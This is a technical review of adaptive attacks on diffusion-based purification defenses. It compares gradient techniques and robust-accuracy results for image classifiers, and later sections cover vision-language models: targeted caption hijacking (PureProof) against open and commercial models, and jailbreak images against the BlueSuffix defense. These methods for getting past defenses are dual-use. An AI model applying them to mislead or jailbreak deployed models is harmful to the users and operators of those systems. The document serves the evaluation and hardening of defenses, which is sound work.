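Researchers developed adaptive attacks on diffusion purifiers mainly using image classifiers, which run quickly and have one correct label per image. They usually attack DiffPure at t = 0.1, protecting a CIFAR-10 classifier against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its reported robust accuracy fell from 70.6% in 2022 to about 47% in 2023, although the defense hadn't changed.

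When an image survives an attack, it may be safe, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that works, and the score is the same in both cases. Missed perturbations are a particular worry with diffusion purifiers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* points out that the purifiers' randomness can mask the gradients that an attack relies on.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

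At t = 0.1, DiffPure runs its denoising network 100 times in a row. Let xᵢ be the image with i steps still to go, so x₁₀₀ is the noised input and x₀ is the purified image. If gᵢ is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to xᵢ, the chain rule gives

gᵢ = Jᵢᵀ gᵢ₋₁

where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of xᵢ₋₁ with respect to xᵢ. The attacker gets g₀ from the classifier and applies the rule 100 times to reach the input.

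This takes a lot of memory because each application needs the values the network computed in that step, and standard software keeps them for every step at once. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that an attack built this way couldn't reach 30 steps with a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor.

The gradient can also vanish or explode. If each step shrinks it by 5%, only 0.6% of it remains after 100 steps. If each step enlarges it by 5%, it ends up about 130 times as large. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a uniform change in size doesn't matter unless the numbers become too small or too large for the computer to represent. But some directions may shrink far more than others, and rounding errors can then be larger than the useful part of the gradient.

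DiffPure also draws fresh noise on every run, so a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next. EOT averages the gradient over several draws, which takes much more computation. With 200 updates and 20 draws per update, the attacker runs the denoising network 400,000 times per image (100 times per draw), not counting the backward passes.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem in their 2022 tests with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process. Leaving out the random noise, suppose the image changes according to dx/dt = h(x, t). The gradient a(t) of the loss with respect to the image at level t then follows an equation of its own:

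da/dt = −(∂h/∂x)ᵀ a

A numerical solver starts from the purified image and follows both equations back to the noised image. It recomputes the intermediate images, so the program doesn't have to store anything for each step.

The gradient is exact only if the recomputed images match the ones the purifier produced. A solver takes steps of finite size, so its errors can build up, and the attacker then follows the gradient of a slightly different purifier. The method also doesn't work for diffusion models defined in discrete steps. Researchers testing those purifiers mostly used BPDA instead, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged.

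### DiffAttack

Kang and colleagues computed the gradient of the actual steps by saving little and recomputing the rest:

1. Run the purifier and store only the image after each step.
2. Go to the last step and rerun it from its stored input, this time keeping the network's internal values.
3. Use these values to pass the gradient back through the step, then delete them.
4. Do the same for the step before, and continue until the gradient reaches the input.

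A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so 100 stored images take about 1.2 MB. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. The network runs each step twice, which takes extra time.

To counter vanishing gradients, Kang and colleagues also gave the attack a goal partway through the process. Let x(t) be the image on its way to being noised and x′(t) the image at the same level on its way back. The attack maximizes

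L_classifier + λ · average over t of [ w(t) · distance( x(t), x′(t) ) ]

where λ and w(t) are weights. The second term pushes the denoised image away from its noised counterpart, so the purifier reconstructs the picture badly. It worked best at levels spread evenly over the whole process.

Their attack also keeps perturbing images that the classifier already gets wrong, because a single error on a randomized defense may be due to chance. The table compares DiffPure's robust accuracy, in percent, under this attack and under the adjoint attack.

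| Dataset and classifier | Budget | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.6 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 4/255 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.9 | 28.1 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 44.4 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 43.2 | 32.8 |

SPSA and Square Attack, which use no gradients, left DiffPure with about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A developer who had tried only those two attacks would have thought DiffPure was nearly unaffected.

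### PGD against AutoAttack

Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, published the same year, reached nearly the same figure without a special loss. They computed gradients directly through the purifier when memory allowed, and otherwise through a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, such as five. They still tested the final images on the real purifier. The attack was PGD with 200 updates and 20 draws per update, run on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

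| Attack on DiffPure, 8/255 | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.5 |
| PGD with adjoint gradients | 74.4 |
| AutoAttack with direct gradients | 63.6 |
| PGD with direct gradients | 46.8 |

Better gradients lowered the accuracy under PGD by almost 28 points. Since 46.8% is so close to Kang and colleagues' 46.9%, the results suggest that DiffAttack's effect also came mostly from accurate gradients and that its extra loss added little.

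AutoAttack was a weaker attack than PGD, although it combines several attacks and is the standard test for adversarial training. One likely reason is that its main component shortens its steps when the loss stops improving. On a randomized defense, the loss goes up and down by chance, so the steps can shrink too early.

Other defenses lost more accuracy. GDMP, the purifier that guides denoising toward the input, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. SODEF, a defense without a diffusion model, scored 57.8% with adjoint gradients and 49.3% with full ones. The model scored 53.7% without SODEF, so the defense had made it slightly easier to attack, which was not visible with adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT and direct gradients, with the surrogate as a fallback.

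### Adding computation until it stops helping

Li and colleagues, who developed the ADBM purifier, attacked DiffPure using full gradients with the same 200 updates and 20 draws. DiffPure with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, had 45.8% robust accuracy under this attack. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.3% for that classifier, and Li and colleagues cite 51.1% from Lee and Kim's method.

They also tested whether more draws or updates would strengthen their attack. Doubling the draws to 40 gave 45.6%, and doubling the updates to 400 gave 46.2%, both within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that increasing either would not help, but it doesn't rule out that a different kind of attack would work better. Each test also scored the finished image on only one purification.

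Attackers without gradients again achieved little. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DiffPure averaged 92.2% accuracy against three attacks that only query the system's output and one transfer attack, compared with 93.9% on clean images. The best adversarially trained classifier in that comparison averaged 81.4%. DiffPure is therefore much harder to attack without gradients through it, so keeping the purifier's weights private helps protect the system, as long as the attacker can't obtain a similar diffusion model.

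### When averaged gradients cancel out

EOT looks for a perturbation that works on the average draw. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this search can miss good attacks. Suppose half of a purifier's draws fail when the attacker brightens a patch of the image, and the other half when the attacker darkens it. The two gradients cancel, so the averaged attack leaves the patch unchanged and no draw fails. An attacker who chose to brighten the patch would succeed half the time.

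They prove that averaging does worse than attacking one group alone if the best perturbations for the two groups are far enough apart. The proof assumes that the loss for each group has a single peak, which may not hold for a neural network, so it shows how averaging can fail but not how often.

DiffHammer purifies the image several times. For each run, it computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, which takes little compute because it doesn't involve the diffusion model. It then estimates which runs share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. It backpropagates the weighted sum through one representative run instead of all of them. This assumes the purifier responds to small changes in the image in much the same way on every run.

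### An attacker who can try again

DiffHammer also changed how researchers count successes. If a perturbation succeeds with probability p on each draw, and the attacker submits the image n times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10% and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With p = 1%, it is about 10% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred.

A test with one draw per image gives about 90% accuracy whether every draw has a 10% chance of failing, or one image in ten fails on every draw and the others never fail. Ten tries would break about 65% of the images in the first case but only 10% in the second.

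Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the risk over M tries needs at least M draws per image. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of surviving M tries is (1 − p)ᴹ, which contains p to the power M, but the expected value of any score based on N draws contains no power of p above N. When they attacked DiffPure, 46.3% of images failed on some draws but not on others, and judging by one draw overstated the robustness against ten tries by 17.9 points.

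The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a smaller budget of 4/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if all ten draws are correct.

| Attack | Average draw (%) | All ten draws correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 76.6 |
| BPDA | 76.3 | 40.8 |
| PGD with EOT | 69.8 | 41.0 |
| DiffHammer | 66.6 | 35.2 |

Even without an attack, nearly a quarter of the images fail at least once in ten purifications. Without this baseline, someone reading a ten-draw score would attribute the purifier's ordinary mistakes to the attack. These mistakes also cluster on certain images. If every clean image had the same 9% error rate, only 39% would pass all ten draws, but 77% do.

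### DiffBreak's case against purification

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, go further and reject the usual explanation of why purification should work. On that explanation, a purifier returns pictures that resemble its training data, whatever the input. An earlier analysis that they cite gives the probability of a purified image x̂ for an input x as proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −α(t) ‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α(t))) )

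where p is the distribution of natural images and α(t) is the share of the picture's variance that remains after noising. An output that looks unnatural has a tiny p(x̂), so the purifier should almost never produce one.

This formula assumes that the score, the direction toward more probable images, is correct. In practice, a neural network estimates the score from an image that the attacker has influenced. Kassis and colleagues argue that the attacker can therefore steer the diffusion model itself into producing images that the classifier gets wrong, rather than only finding a perturbation that survives purification.

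Their theorem expresses this by writing the network's parameters at each step as a function of the input, θₓ. It states that an attack that follows the gradient through the purifier in effect maximizes

E[ probability of a wrong label for x̂ ], over the parameters θₓ at every step

The proof rewrites the average over purified images as an average over whole denoising paths, then moves the derivative inside the average. The network's weights never change, so the parameters θₓ just describe its changing behavior. The theorem explains why training a purifier on natural images doesn't guarantee safety. It doesn't determine how large a perturbation the attacker needs or how often a successful one exists within a given budget, so the strength of the case against the purifier depends on the experiments.

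### Correcting the gradients

Kassis and colleagues found errors in earlier programs that recompute steps to save memory, and corrected them in a module called DiffGrad. The main problems were:

- **Too few draws.** Earlier programs purified the copies for EOT one after another, which kept their number low and the gradient noisy. DiffGrad purifies them in parallel, up to 128 at a time on CIFAR-10.
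- **Mismatched noise levels.** A widely used software library rounds the times at which it calls the denoising network. If the recomputation doesn't round in the same way, it uses slightly different levels from the original run.
- **Different random noise.** Some guided purifiers make calculations that depend on the noise, so the recomputation has to reuse exactly the same noise.
- **Missing guidance.** Guidance often consists of a gradient, so the attacker needs the derivative of a gradient. Standard software leaves this out unless the programmer asks for it.

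The last error matters most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. If the gradient through the guidance is missing, the attacker gets no useful information about how to change the input. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the gradient restored, only 2.7% of images were classified correctly in all 128 draws, and 25.8% were classified correctly by majority vote. The majority-vote figure is the fairer comparison, since 128 draws would also expose many ordinary mistakes.

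On DiffPure with a single draw per image, the corrections mattered less than Kassis and colleagues suggest. They measured 48.1% accuracy under attack, slightly above the earlier results from Lee and Kim and from the ADBM paper, though their attack used only ten updates instead of 200. Changing the number of draws lowered accuracy more.

### One draw against a majority vote

Kassis and colleagues argue against relying on a single random purification. They propose to purify each image K times, classify every copy and return the most common label.

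If single draws fail only occasionally, a majority vote over several draws rarely fails. If the wrong draws all agree on one label, the attacker needs at least five of them to win a nine-draw vote.

| Chance that one draw fails | Chance that the vote of nine fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 9.9% |
| 70% | 90.1% |

If an attack succeeds on 10% of draws, voting reduces the probability that at least one of ten submissions succeeds from 65% to about 0.9%. But voting helps the attacker if the attack succeeds on more than half of the draws, and it multiplies the compute needed for purification by the number of votes.

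The next table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten draws. The attacks ran for up to 100 updates on 256 images, and all except BPDA used the corrected gradients. "Standard" is AutoAttack without additions for diffusion models.

| Purifier | Attack | All ten draws correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.8 | 72.3 |
| | Standard | 17.2 | 39.5 |
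| | DiffAttack | 15.6 | 39.5 |
| | DiffHammer | 10.2 | 38.3 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.7 | 53.5 |
| | Standard | 7.0 | 16.8 |
| | DiffAttack | 3.9 | 14.5 |
| | DiffHammer | 7.8 | 25.4 |

The vote more than doubles DiffPure's score under the standard attack, but most images are still misclassified. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight draws and the WideResNet-50-2 classifier, 12.1% of images were classified correctly on every draw and 29.7% were classified correctly by the vote.

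Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffAttack and DiffHammer add nothing once the gradients are accurate, and can even hinder the attack. The majority scores mostly support this conclusion. DiffHammer beats the standard attack on DiffPure by three images out of 256 and does much worse than it on GDMP. On one ImageNet classifier, DiffAttack left accuracy at 42.2%, while the standard attack left it at 32.8%.

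Their dismissal of the differences in the other column as noise is less convincing. Against DiffPure, DiffHammer broke 18 more images than the standard attack when one success in ten was enough, a gap of more than twice its standard error. Its designers also built it for this situation. An attacker who needs only one success may do well to concentrate on the weakest draws, while one who has to win a vote can't ignore the rest.

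How many tries to allow the attacker is partly the tester's choice. Ten makes sense for a login page that locks people out after repeated failures. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam or phishing filter may have no such limit, so an attack with even a small chance of success per try will almost certainly succeed eventually.

### Smooth perturbations

Kassis and colleagues used low-frequency perturbations, which change neighboring pixels together, to defeat the vote. At t = 0.1, the noise in one pixel is about 5.4 times as large as a change of 8/255. If 64 neighboring pixels all change in the same direction, the noise in their average is eight times smaller, or about 0.7 times the change. The shift remains detectable on almost every draw of the noise, and the denoiser is unlikely to remove it because real pictures also contain smooth shading.

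Their method adapts an attack on image watermarks. It passes the image through a series of smoothing filters whose strength varies from pixel to pixel, and optimizes these filters together with a direct change to the pixels. The result must stay within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two images and roughly follows human judgments of similarity. This limit replaces the budget ε.

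Even under majority voting, with 128 votes on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept only 2.7% and 3.1% accuracy with two classifiers. It kept 0.0% with all three ImageNet classifiers, and GDMP never kept more than 0.4%. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.8%.

The smooth perturbations may change pixels by more than 8/255, so these figures don't show that DiffPure fails completely at that limit. Kassis and colleagues take the 0.05 threshold from earlier work and show example images, but they didn't test whether people notice the changes. For an operator, though, whether an altered image looks ordinary matters more than the size of its largest pixel change, and by that standard this is the most damaging result against DiffPure.

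### Does the robustness come from randomness?

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had offered another explanation for DiffPure's remaining accuracy. They suspected that it comes mainly from the attacker being unable to predict the purifier's random noise, and tested this by telling the attacker exactly what that noise would be.

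In a comparison of two versions of DiffPure, one added fresh noise both before and during denoising, while the other added noise only at the start and then denoised deterministically with DDIM. When the attacker knew the initial noise, the DDIM version lost almost all its robustness. The other version kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. This is evidence against the idea that the initial noise protects the classifier by drowning out the perturbation, because both versions should then have coped about equally well.

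Liu and colleagues also found that the classifier's loss rises steeply in the attack direction that works best when the attacker knows the purifier's random noise, and much more slowly in the direction found with EOT. In an adversarially trained model, the loss stays fairly flat in every direction. On this evidence, the diffusion purifier keeps the attacker from finding the steep direction but doesn't remove it.

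They conclude that purifiers have little ability to remove adversarial perturbations. That holds for perturbations computed through the purifier but not for a grey-box attacker's, since DiffPure restored accuracy almost completely in Nie and colleagues' grey-box test. A perturbation made for one known random draw may also fail on the next, so the experiment applies to an attacker who knows the random seed. Most attackers don't know it, and randomness protects against them on a single try, but the protection weakens if they can resubmit the image.

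DiffPure scores much lower when the attack uses more draws per update. It scored 69.0% against PGD with 20 updates and one draw per update, 56.0% with ten draws per update, and 48.9% with 200 updates and 20 draws per update. Liu and colleagues propose making the gradients even more variable, so that attackers need more draws. Adding a second source of noise during denoising improved robustness but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

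They also fine-tuned the diffusion model on perturbations whose values had been replaced with Gaussian ones in the same rank order, to resemble the noise the model was trained on. This raised DiffPure's score under the strongest of these attacks from 48.9% to 55.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the score rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%. Under the weaker ten-draw attack, the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 version scored 62.1%. Kassis and colleagues cite this figure as DiffPure's and report lowering it to 48.1%. The correct baseline for plain DiffPure is 56.0%, so their attack lowers the score by about 8 points instead of 14.

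The computing time an attack needs also gives some protection. Liu and colleagues took about seven days on eight RTX 4090 GPUs to attack 1,024 images of 224 × 224 pixels, with 200 updates and 20 draws. That is a lot of computing for a researcher, but it comes to about 1.3 GPU-hours per image, which is easily manageable for someone who wants to alter one valuable image.

### How strong is TARO's test?

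TARO, the purifier that updates an image using several noise levels at once, is the main counterexample to DiffBreak's conclusion. Wesego and Rooshenas ran the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 against four purifiers.

| Purifier | Accuracy under the low-frequency attack (%) |
|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0 |
| DiffPure with an EDM diffusion model | 0.0 |
| AAOpt | 85.4 |
| TARO combined with AAOpt | 90.1 |

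AAOpt, an earlier method of theirs, optimizes the image with the help of a second network trained to recognize adversarial perturbations. The table has no result for TARO alone, and AAOpt alone accounts for most of the resistance. The test therefore provides more evidence about optimizing the image with a model of known attacks than about TARO's use of several noise levels.

The test used 64 images, repeated three times, with 100 updates and 20 draws per update. A score of 90% on 64 images has a standard error of about four points, so the lead over AAOpt is uncertain, but sampling error can't explain the gap to 0.0%. Kassis and colleagues used 128 draws on CIFAR-10. Twenty draws were clearly enough to defeat DiffPure, but defeating TARO may take more.

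A bigger question is whether the attack received accurate gradients. TARO's optimization loop changes the image in steps of the form

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ − η ∇L(zᵢ)

where η is the step size. The derivative of this step is I − η∇²L(zᵢ), where I is the identity matrix. If the attacker's software treats ∇L as a constant, the second term disappears and the derivative becomes the identity. The attack has then turned into BPDA without the tester's noticing.

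Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing term when attacking CLIPure, the method that purifies embeddings. The robust accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10, reported as 91.1% and 88.0% under AutoAttack, both fell to 0.0%.

Their own main test of TARO doesn't use full gradients either. It runs PGD for 20 updates and approximates the gradient by passing it through the purifier in one step. TARO alone scores 88.3% on this test. In a separate AutoAttack test on 128 images, with gradients through the whole optimization, TARO alone scores 71.1% and TARO combined with AAOpt scores 87.5%. They describe full gradients only for this AutoAttack test, so the low-frequency result may rest on weaker gradients.

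PGD with direct gradients can also be a stronger attack than AutoAttack. It left DiffPure with about 17 points less accuracy, but the TARO paper has no PGD test with full gradients. The paper does show that TARO's accuracy barely changes when the purifier stops treating its target image as fixed. This is reassuring, but that check also used the one-step approximation.

In another test, the combined purifier had 94.7% accuracy against perturbations computed to attack DiffPure. That attacker didn't know about TARO, so the result provides little evidence of robustness against an adaptive attacker.

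The defense in these tests also combined 20 draws per image. Its scores are therefore more comparable to DiffBreak's majority votes than to single-purification accuracy, and they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed by resubmitting an image to a version that runs once. A harder test would run PGD through every optimization step, add updates and draws until accuracy stopped falling, and report individual draws as well as the combined answer.

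## Attacks through the diffusion purifier on vision-language models

Researchers have tested diffusion purifiers much less thoroughly in front of VLMs than in front of image classifiers. Most of the published attacks don't account for the purifier, and the few that do are meant to change the model's description of a picture, not to jailbreak the model.

### From one label to a written answer

Unlike a classifier's label, which is either right or wrong, a VLM's caption can be partly right, and many different captions can be correct for the same image. An attack that lowers the probability of one reference caption may therefore only change the model's wording. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues attacked several reference captions or answers per image at once.

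The gradient also has to pass through two large systems. If P is the purifier, J_P its matrix of derivatives and L the VLM's loss, then

∇ₓ L(P(x), p, y) = J_P(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(z, p, y), evaluated at z = P(x)

The attacker can compute the gradient through the VLM first, free that memory and then backpropagate through the purifier. The two steps don't have to fit in memory together, but their running times add up. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a classifier through a diffusion purifier handled only 16 images a day per A100, with 100 updates each. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of images with hidden instructions, needed about 3.5 hours to update one image 2,000 times on MiniGPT-4 without any purifier.

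The attacker often can't compute this gradient. Someone who posts a picture online may not know which VLM will read it or which purifier will process it first, so they have to use substitutes for both.

The difficulty also depends on the attacker's goal. Causing any wrong caption is easier than making the model describe something specific. A jailbreak has to change how the model responds to harmful requests, whatever the picture shows.

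### DiffCAP's adaptive test

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP, their purifier that stops adding noise once the image's embedding is stable, against an attacker who knows about it. The attack perturbed images within a budget of 8/255 to spoil captions and answers. It ran the real purifier on the forward pass and used BPDA on the backward pass, treating the purifier's Jacobian J_P as the identity matrix. A second version added EOT with three draws per update. Both versions ran for 50 updates on 100 images per dataset.

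The table gives CIDEr scores for captions (COCO and Flickr30k) and percent accuracy for questions (TextVQA and VQAv2). APGD is the ordinary attack, which does not account for the purifier.

| Model and dataset | DiffCAP | No attack | APGD | BPDA | BPDA + EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | Off | 90.1 | 4.7 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| | On | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | Off | 63.9 | 4.9 | 19.1 | 15.5 |
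| | On | 62.7 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | Off | 23.1 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| | On | 18.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | Off | 46.2 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| | On | 47.1 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | Off | 125.9 | 11.3 | 21.9 | 19.5 |
| | On | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | Off | 81.7 | 8.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| | On | 78.0 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
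| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | Off | 36.9 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| | On | 25.1 | 22.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | Off | 74.3 | 23.4 | 25.7 | 27.1 |
| | On | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 |

With DiffCAP, the adaptive attacks lowered scores by about 5 points on average, and 12.5 at most, compared with purified clean images. Fu and colleagues credit the varying noise level, which they say makes simple gradient approximations ineffective.

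However, the attacks were probably far from full strength. With both models and all four datasets, both adaptive versions damaged the undefended model less than APGD did. On COCO with OpenFlamingo, APGD lowered the caption score to 4.7, while BPDA lowered it only to 27.1. Some of this gap is expected, because a perturbation optimized to survive purification isn't optimized for the undefended model.

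But even APGD was weak in this test, leaving LLaVA-1.5 with 23.4% accuracy on VQAv2 at a budget of 8/255. In Fu and colleagues' main experiments, a longer attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered that accuracy to 0.0%. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a thorough search with the larger budget should do at least as well.

DiffPure also looks strong in this test. Fu and colleagues report that, when LLaVA-1.5 captioned COCO images under BPDA, DiffPure at t = 0.075 scored 11.7 points below DiffCAP. This implies a score of about 104 for DiffPure, or 83% of the undefended model's score on clean images. DiffPure also looked strong under BPDA on CIFAR-10, but it looked weaker when researchers attacked it with accurate gradients.

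As with JPEG, an attacker who uses the identity matrix wastes updates on changes that the purifier erases. A better attack would hold the noise level fixed at the value DiffCAP chose on the forward pass and compute the gradient through the denoising steps. Because DiffCAP uses fewer steps, this should take less computation than attacking DiffPure the same way.

Fu and colleagues don't report whether more updates or draws would have lowered the scores further. Lin and colleagues check this in their adaptive attacks on web pages by tripling the number of updates. They also check that accuracy doesn't rise with the budget.

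### PureProof's substitute models

*PureProof*, a 2026 paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, studies the harder problem of attacking a VLM and a purifier without access to either. The attacker chooses a target description and tries to perturb an unrelated photograph so that the VLM gives that description even after the photograph is purified.

The method uses a publicly available diffusion model and CLIP encoders as substitutes for the models in the system under attack. It adds a random amount of noise to the perturbed photograph, and the diffusion model estimates the clean image in a single step. The CLIP encoders compare this estimate with a picture of the target, and the method changes the perturbation to make the two more similar. Because the noise level varies, the search favors perturbations that preserve the target's meaning after denoising at many noise levels.

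The estimate depends heavily on the random noise, which makes the gradient unstable. PureProof therefore adds fresh noise to the estimate several times and averages the results. If ℓ is the loss, m the estimate without the fresh noise (apart from the usual fading) and σ the noise's standard deviation, then

E[ℓ] ≈ ℓ(m) + ½ σ² · tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the loss's second derivatives at m. The second term is large where the loss curves upward sharply, so averaging steers the search away from perturbations that work only for one particular draw of noise. The approximation explains this smoothing, but it can't predict how often the attack succeeds. In a check on 20 images, successive gradients pointed in more similar directions when the attack used the extra noise.

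A single-step estimate also saves time. One update takes 1.8 seconds, compared with 44.7 seconds for an adapted version of DiffAttack, which computes gradients through every denoising step. These timings come from Papernotes' *PureProof*, a third-party summary whose scores match the paper's supplement where the two overlap.

The supplement to *PureProof* compares the attack with an adapted version of DiffBreak's corrected gradients. Both attacks used substitute models and had the same kind of target. The table shows how similar the VLM's answers were to the target text after purification, with a maximum of 1. DiffPure ran at t = 0.15 and GDMP at t = 0.18. LM, which optimizes the image directly, made five updates.

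| VLM | Attack | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Adapted DiffBreak gradient | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.492 |
| | PureProof | 0.598 | 0.554 | 0.623 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Adapted DiffBreak gradient | 0.468 | 0.459 | 0.463 |
| | PureProof | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-VL | Adapted DiffBreak gradient | 0.363 | 0.360 | 0.343 |
| | PureProof | 0.449 | 0.414 | 0.461 |

PureProof scored higher in all nine comparisons. According to the supplement, this is because DiffBreak's method makes the gradient more accurate but doesn't deal with the purifier's randomness. Another likely reason is that the gradient was computed through a substitute, so it was accurate for the substitute rather than for the system being attacked. This result therefore doesn't conflict with the classifier tests, where the attacker had the actual purifier and classifier.

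The purifiers also rank differently here than on CIFAR-10. GDMP resisted PureProof best on all three models, but on CIFAR-10 it lost far more accuracy than DiffPure when attackers used accurate gradients. A purifier's performance against one attack therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance against another.

In the DiffPure and GDMP tests, the attacker knew more than "black-box" suggests. Both purifiers used the Guided Diffusion model, which Papernotes also names as the attacker's substitute. The attack sampled noise levels up to 0.15, which is DiffPure's setting. LM is a better test of an unknown purifier because it used a different diffusion model, and PureProof did even better against LM.

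Changing the noise level may not help the defender much. PureProof's success against DiffPure rose as the attack's highest noise level went from 0.05 to 0.15, then changed little up to 0.25. An attacker who doesn't know the purifier's setting could probably cover a wide range of noise levels with little loss of success.

### What the similarity score means

To compute the similarity score, researchers embed the VLM's answer and the target text with a CLIP text encoder, take the cosine similarity, and average the result over five encoders. Even unrelated texts score above zero. When Fu and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 on clean images with randomly chosen target captions, the average was 0.419, and a single encoder gave 0.619.

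Those figures come from a test of DiffCAP against AttackVLM, an earlier targeted attack that doesn't account for purification. One version of AttackVLM raised the score to 0.730, and DiffCAP lowered it to 0.465. A second version, which also queries the model, raised the score to 0.763, and DiffCAP lowered it to 0.435. PureProof scored 0.545 on MiniGPT-4 behind DiffPure, which is between the score for unrelated text and the score for a successful attack with no purifier. The comparison is only rough because the images and targets differed.

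The score also can't show whether an answer states the target, shares a few words with it or describes a similar scene, so PureProof used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The table gives the figures from Papernotes for a budget of 16/255. "Full" is the percentage of attempts that succeeded completely, and "any" also includes those that partly misled the model.

| VLM | Similarity, DiffPure | Full, DiffPure | Any, DiffPure | Full, LM | Any, LM |
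|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.598 | 12.3 | 76.8 | 18.6 | 77.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.565 | 17.8 | 78.1 | 22.5 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.523 | 8.6 | 85.4 | 20.7 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.449 | 13.3 | 77.5 | 25.6 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.546 | 11.0 | 77.0 | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.529 | 11.0 | 73.0 | not given | not given |

When DiffPure purifies the images first, Qwen3-VL has the lowest similarity score but the second-highest rate of fully successful attacks. Models differ in the wording and length of their responses, so the similarity score is useful for comparing attacks on one model but not for deciding which model is safest.

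The rates of partial success are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a purifier can also make a model misdescribe a clean image, and Papernotes gives no figure for purified clean images. A weaker attack, apparently adapted from DiffHammer, at least partly misled the four open models in 37% to 42% of attempts when DiffPure purified the images, but it almost never succeeded fully. Full success is rarer but easier to interpret, since a purifier's mistakes would hardly ever produce the attacker's chosen description.

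These rates are averages over ten trials, so they don't show how much an attacker would gain by resubmitting an image. For Qwen3-VL behind DiffPure, the chance of at least one full success in ten submissions could be from 13.3% to 76%, depending on how much the successes cluster on the same images.

For the GPT-5 and Gemini tests, the researchers purified the images themselves before sending them to the models. In one example, GPT-5 described a clean photograph as a green chameleon on a leaf, but described the attacked version as a bathroom sink area both before and after purification with DiffPure. Newer models have superseded GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results show that the attack could affect commercial models of that generation but don't show how well it works on current ones.

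Papernotes also reports that attacks which ignore diffusion, including FOA, never succeeded fully behind any of the purifiers. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports weaker results for DiffPure in tests on four open models. Behind DiffPure, FOA succeeded in 16.9% of attempts and the paper's own attack, PRAF-Attack, succeeded in 42.7%. PRAF-Attack doesn't compute gradients through the purifier. The paper suggests that its perturbations survive because they encode large structures instead of fine pixel detail, which would fit the success of smooth perturbations against classifiers. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, and the difference in FOA's results suggests that the PureProof tests used a stricter standard of success or stronger purification.

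### Jailbreaks through the purifier

A search of preprints in December 2026 found no published test in which the attacker computed a jailbreak image through both a diffusion purifier and the VLM behind it, though a little-known one may exist. In the main evaluations of purifiers against jailbreaks, Qi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all purified images that the attacker had computed on the VLM alone.

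Zhao and colleagues ran the closest published test on BlueSuffix, which combines DiffPure with two text defenses. They reran the attack on inputs that BlueSuffix had already processed. The average success rate barely rose, though it went from 6.2% to 9.3% for requests about illegal activity. The attack didn't use a gradient through the purifier. The test also can't isolate the purifier's effect, because the text defenses would have blocked many jailbreaks even if the image part of the attack had survived purification. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks might get around the defense.

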